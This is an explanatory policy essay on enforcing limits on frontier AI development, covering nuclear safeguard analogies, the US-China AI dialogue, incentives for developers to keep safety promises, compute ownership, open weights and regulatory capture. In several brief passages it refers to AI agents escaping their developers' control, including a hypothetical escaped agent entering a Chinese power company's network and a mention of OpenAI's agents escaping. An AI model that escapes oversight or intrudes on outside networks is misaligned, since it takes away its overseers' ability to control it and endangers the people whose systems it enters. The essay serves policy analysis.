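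The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so ten days after the finding. The finding did not cause Israel's attack by itself, because Israel had its own reasons and had prepared for longer than a day. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the country's stock of enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre might similarly end a 94-day run but leave outsiders knowing less about the next one.

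A compute treaty would have some advantages over this system. Chips wear out and become outdated, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a country cut off from new chips gradually falls behind. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. But a one-month detection target is too slow for a limit that 30,000 chips can pass in a day. Inspectors would have to control large clusters before a training run, because if they only detected the violation afterwards, the state would already have a finished model that it could copy.

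It is also unclear whether the technology would convince a rival. According to the board, the most optimistic experts estimate that hardware able to verify claims between hostile states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while others think it is impossible. One simpler option is a tamper-detecting power meter, which measures how hard the chips are working but not what they are computing. Rivals could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.

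The nuclear comparison is weakest on which states must accept safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts its five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from compulsory safeguards, but an AI treaty would be of little use unless it bound both countries. Treaties that impose equal obligations on rivals are the closer precedent, and their remedies are weak. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, no neutral body could settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

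Slow negotiation is a further difficulty. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American plan for international control of nuclear material to the speech that began serious talks, and another four until the IAEA's statute came into force. The hypothetical company could complete 42 runs of 94 days each in those eleven years.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the United States calls the technology "super intelligence". The channel could be useful in a case like the July attack. If an escaped American agent entered a Chinese power company's network, American officials could tell Beijing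 that nobody had ordered the intrusion. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is otherwise unclear how either side would reassure the other.

Neither statement defines an incident, and the hypothetical test result might not count as one because no agent has escaped. The agreement has no compute limit, inspections, judge or penalty, so neither side has anything to enforce under it. The Straits Times also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

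When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The new understanding is broader but less firmly recorded than the one Presidents Biden and Xi publicly reached in 2024, which was that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

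Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expect Beijing to retaliate against further restrictions with similar measures. The United States uses its strongest tool, control over chips, for competition as well as safety, so China has reason to doubt any safety demand that accompanies those controls.

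Suppose American intelligence learned of the test result at the hypothetical Chinese company. The United States could use the new channel to ask for a halt, but Beijing could refuse or not reply. Washington could then threaten to withhold chips. It already withholds the best ones, but it still has some licences it could revoke. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Revoking those licences might slow the company's next model, but it would not affect the chips already in use for this one.

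## How the structure of the AI industry changes enforcement

The US government can threaten to withhold chips only because a few companies make the best ones. Other features of the industry also affect enforcement, such as how many frontier developers there are, whether they own their computers, whether they publish their weights, and how much governments depend on them. A feature that strengthens one means of enforcement may weaken another.

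### The number of developers

Most enforcement is easier when there are few developers. An agency with few staff can study each company closely, and the companies can watch one another. Having few developers helps most with enforcing norms, because companies that deal with each other year after year can punish a broken promise later.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers as facing a choice in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. Each company would do better to keep going if it faced this choice only once, but the choice recurs, so the result depends on how much the companies value future cooperation.

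Suppose that the leading developers all promise to halt training at a danger level, and that each gains V a year from the arrangement through public trust and a lower risk of disaster. One company can gain G by breaking the promise once, but the others will then stop cooperating for good. Let d be the weight the company gives to the next year, so that $1 billion next year is worth d × $1 billion today. (In the earlier formula for broken promises, d was the chance of discovery.) The cooperation it would lose is worth dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV/(1 − d). The company therefore keeps its promise if

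G ≤ dV/(1 − d)

If V is $1 billion, the limit is $4 billion when d is 0.8 but only $1 billion when d is 0.5. The hypothetical company, which would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise, keeps it when d is 0.8 and breaks it when d is 0.5.

A company that expects to gain a lead no rival could ever close has less reason to value later cooperation. Suppose its ordinary d is 0.8, but it believes there is a 40 per cent chance each year that someone wins the race for good. Cooperation then has only a 60 per cent chance of surviving until the next year, so d falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the limit falls to about $920 million. The belief also raises G, because skipping a safeguard might win the company the whole market.

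*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls durable technological leads a false promise. Recent evidence supports this view. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, models with openly published weights have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January. But companies act on their beliefs, and a manager who expects AI to speed up its own development may think the next lead will last.

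A breach is harder to notice when there are more developers. Five companies form 10 pairs that must watch each other, while twenty form 190. If rivals have only a 50% chance of noticing a breach, the limit halves, from $4 billion to $2 billion when d is 0.8. Punishment also becomes harder, because each company loses something by refusing to work with the offender and would rather leave that to the others.

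Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the more developers act independently on imperfect information, the more likely it is that one of them will release something harmful by mistake. If well-intentioned developers each have an independent 95 per cent chance of avoiding such a mistake in a given year, the chance that all of them avoid it is 77 per cent with five developers but only 36 per cent with twenty.

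Effective self-regulation needs a direct way to sanction companies that break the rules, but such sanctions may violate antitrust law, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* This may be a problem even for a small group of companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety. Courts might reject the same defense from AI developers that agreed among themselves to slow down. A statute requiring the slowdown would avoid most of this risk.

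### The nuclear industry's example

American nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-policing. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that, around 2010, a team of about 20 people spent five to six weeks assessing each plant every two years. A third of the team were INPO's own inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other operators for that inspection only.

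INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and its president revealed the grades to the chief executives of all 26 operators at a private meeting. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with top grades and would probably have withdrawn cover from any company that left INPO.

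INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC then ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The process took more than three years, enough time for a dozen consecutive 94-day AI training runs.

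The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appears to have improved safety, and reported that radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

AI developers do not meet INPO's first condition, peer inspection. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI come from outside organisations, and rivals do not inspect each other. Lending engineers for inspections was easier for power companies, which mostly sold electricity in separate regions. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of INPO's advisory board expects few AI firms to part with key employees or risk leaks of intellectual property. He suggests that a review body could instead hire engineers who are worried about AI safety.

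Such a body may soon exist. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would set standards for incident reports and auditors' qualifications, but its planners were still debating whether it should test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

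Developers partly meet the second condition, that one firm's accident can hurt the others. Trout argues that an AI disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation already covers several companies. But customers who leave a careless developer can move to a rival, which then profits from the accident. The developers also have no mutual insurer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophic risks and encourage them to form a mutual insurer. He says his employer did not fund the research.

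Shared exposure can also give companies a reason to hide problems. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed the two to settle. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, founded after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, is another warning. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports research showing that after the programme began, one company's accident did less harm to other companies' share prices, even though the programme had not made its members perform better.

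The third condition is a regulator that can act when peer pressure fails, and the AI industry meets it only weakly. California and the EU can sue or fine developers, but neither can revoke a licence to train. The INPO adviser thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the American government has lost the ability to intervene credibly. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, however, describes a shutdown of the Fable 5 model in mid-2026 as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight. Both views may be right, because a government can be able to intervene drastically but have no staff or procedure for following up a poor inspection report.

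Even INPO depends on newcomers choosing to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though several others said they might join later. The NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator withdraws because the industry polices itself, self-policing loses one of the conditions that made it work.

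### Concentration among chip makers and cloud companies

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government could therefore learn where most of the chips are by questioning a few companies. It could also punish a developer by limiting the developer's future supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments might bar a company that breaks the rules from accumulating a large concentration of advanced chips.

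But concentration on this scale does not prevent evasion. By Epoch's middle estimates, the five leading developers used computing power equivalent to 6.1 million H100 chips in December 2025, so the world total was presumably larger. The 29 per cent outside the five big owners would then be equivalent to at least 1.8 million H100s, about 60 times what the hypothetical run needs. If large cloud companies refused to serve the developer, one willing smaller provider might be able to supply enough computing power.

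Controls built into Nvidia's chips would also not cover the chips Google designs. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* Google's designs therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total. An agency would need rules for every major design, although TSMC manufactures almost all of them.

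### Developers that own their data centres

The table gives the middle estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
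| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 48 per cent of the developers' total computing power and own very little of their hardware, so a cloud cut-off could reach about half of the total. For the rest, an enforcer would have to order a company to switch off its own machines. The share that cloud companies could cut off may shrink, because both companies are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

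Ownership ties and competition complicate enforcement even in the rented half. Microsoft has held about 27 per cent of OpenAI since October 2025, and Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025. SpaceX rents computing power to its competitors Anthropic and Google. These relationships strengthen the case for letting a public agency decide on cut-offs.

But fines work better against a developer with a rich parent. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. If the European Commission counted the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases, the AI Act's 3 per cent cap would be $12 billion, compared with $600 million for the hypothetical company. A large parent can also pay more compensation before going bankrupt, and has other products whose reputation could suffer.

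The size of these fleets could also leave regulators little time to stop a training run midway. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If OpenAI could use its research half for one job as efficiently as the hypothetical company uses its 30,000 chips, the 94-day run would take little more than three days. Real training runs do not speed up in proportion to the number of chips, and developers need chips for other research, but a regulator may still have days to act instead of months. Conditions set before training, such as isolated clusters and automatic pauses for testing, are therefore better suited to the largest developers.

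### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights makes false safety claims easier to expose, because anyone with enough hardware can test the model for dangerous abilities without asking the developer. But it also leaves fewer remedies, because a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone leaked the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people continued to share them.

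As with stolen weights, an enforcer can fine the developer afterwards, but to prevent the release, the law must require testing before publication or give the enforcer power to block the model. This makes licences and interim orders more valuable, and lawsuits that take years less valuable. If the four-month lag holds, an enforcer that temporarily keeps a closed model off the market could expect an open model of similar general ability about four months later, unless it can also stop the open one. The lag is an average across many abilities, so open models may trail by more or less in hacking.

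Norms are difficult to apply because some developers think publishing their models is the safer choice. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. Open access helps people who defend computer networks and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. But if an open model proves more useful to attackers than to defenders, nobody can undo the release.

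### State-backed developers and dependent governments

A government that owns a developer can order it to stop without proving a violation. Fines are less useful, since they mostly move public money from one account to another. The government may also want the model so much that it is reluctant to enforce the rules. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing nuclear technology and ensuring its safety from 1946 until Congress split the agency in 1974, and critics accused it of neglecting safety.

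States control some of the AI developers they back more fully than others. City governments, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, have put money into Zhipu, which also has private investors. By contrast, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute, trained Falcon 180B and published its weights in 2023. The training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6ND, which is below the EU's threshold. A centre like this has few customers or shareholders to lose, so norms that rely on pressure from them have little effect. A foreign regulator that punished it would also start a dispute with its government.

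Governments can depend on private developers almost as heavily. Chatham House (2026) argues that companies rather than states increasingly control frontier models and the computing power behind them, and that countries such as Britain have put innovation ahead of regulation. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A minister who halts a leading developer's training therefore risks lowering share prices and the value of pensions. Trout adds that companies have less reason to prevent a disaster if they expect a government to rescue them afterwards.

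A government can also have leverage over AI companies that depend on it as a customer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A large customer can demand safeguards in a contract and refuse to renew it, often without having to prove in court that the company broke the law. But the threat not to renew is weak if the government has no other supplier, or if the contract is a small part of the company's revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $200 million is 1 per cent of one year's revenue.

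### Revenue thresholds and well-funded newcomers

California's revenue threshold of $500 million spares small companies the cost of writing frameworks and hiring compliance staff. For now, the compute threshold also spares most of them, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million at the chip price assumed earlier. The revenue test will matter more as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved twice, the same run would cost $28 million, and a fixed compute threshold would start to cover much smaller firms.

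The revenue test is weak because investors can pay for a frontier model long before customers do. Safe Superintelligence, an American company founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. That sum would cover the chip costs of 22 training runs like the hypothetical one. The company is not publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but a newcomer that did so with investors' money before selling a product would face no penalty under SB 53.

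Newcomers may also be less careful. Most of the reactor companies that hesitate to join INPO have never built a reactor, and Camacho reports that some have a different safety culture from the established operators. But a young AI company may have been founded by experienced safety researchers. A large revenue doesn't guarantee caution either, since OpenAI's agents escaped even though it is one of the best-funded developers in the world.

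Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes replacing the revenue test with a spending test. Its rules would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million in the past year. This would include a newcomer financed by investors or a state-owned laboratory that sells nothing, and would spare small firms once a training run of that size became cheap. But spending is harder to measure than revenue, especially if a developer uses its parent company's chips without paying the market price. A legislature could solve this by valuing the chips at ordinary rental prices.

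### Regulatory capture

Developers that employ most of the experts may shape the rules they must obey. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States now go straight into the private sector, and that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Academic researchers often rely on corporate partners for computing power. An agency may therefore have to rely on the companies it regulates to learn what is dangerous.

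OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is the clearest example of a company offering to write its own rules. OpenAI published this blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the week its chief executive met congressional leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would write the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. It would keep many of the states' safety duties and strengthen the federal centre that tests models, so it is not proof of regulatory capture. But it would also remove state enforcers, one of which later sued OpenAI.

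Officials and companies also draw on the same small group of people. The candidates to lead the new industry body included Sriram Krishnan, formerly a top AI adviser in the Trump administration. Asianet Newsable reports that a possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, already advised the federal testing centre and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. These ties make it important for agencies to publish conflicts of interest, though they don't show that anyone acted improperly. A rule against all such ties might exclude many of the best-qualified people.

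Companies also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, soon announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. But AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. TechCentral reports that Anthropic's chief executive has argued for a federal agency with power to block unsafe models, while Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. This disagreement makes it harder for the industry as a whole to capture regulators, though one company could still win rules that favour it over its rivals.

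Governments have acted against the largest developers, which is the strongest evidence against general capture. California and Florida have both sued OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, and the European Commission has demanded answers about escaped agents. None of these actions has yet produced a penalty, so they are better evidence of independence in opening cases than in finishing them. The actions also came from separate authorities with different voters, budgets and legal powers. If a federal law left enforcement to one agency, companies would not have to follow several sets of rules, but they would also have only one enforcer to win over.
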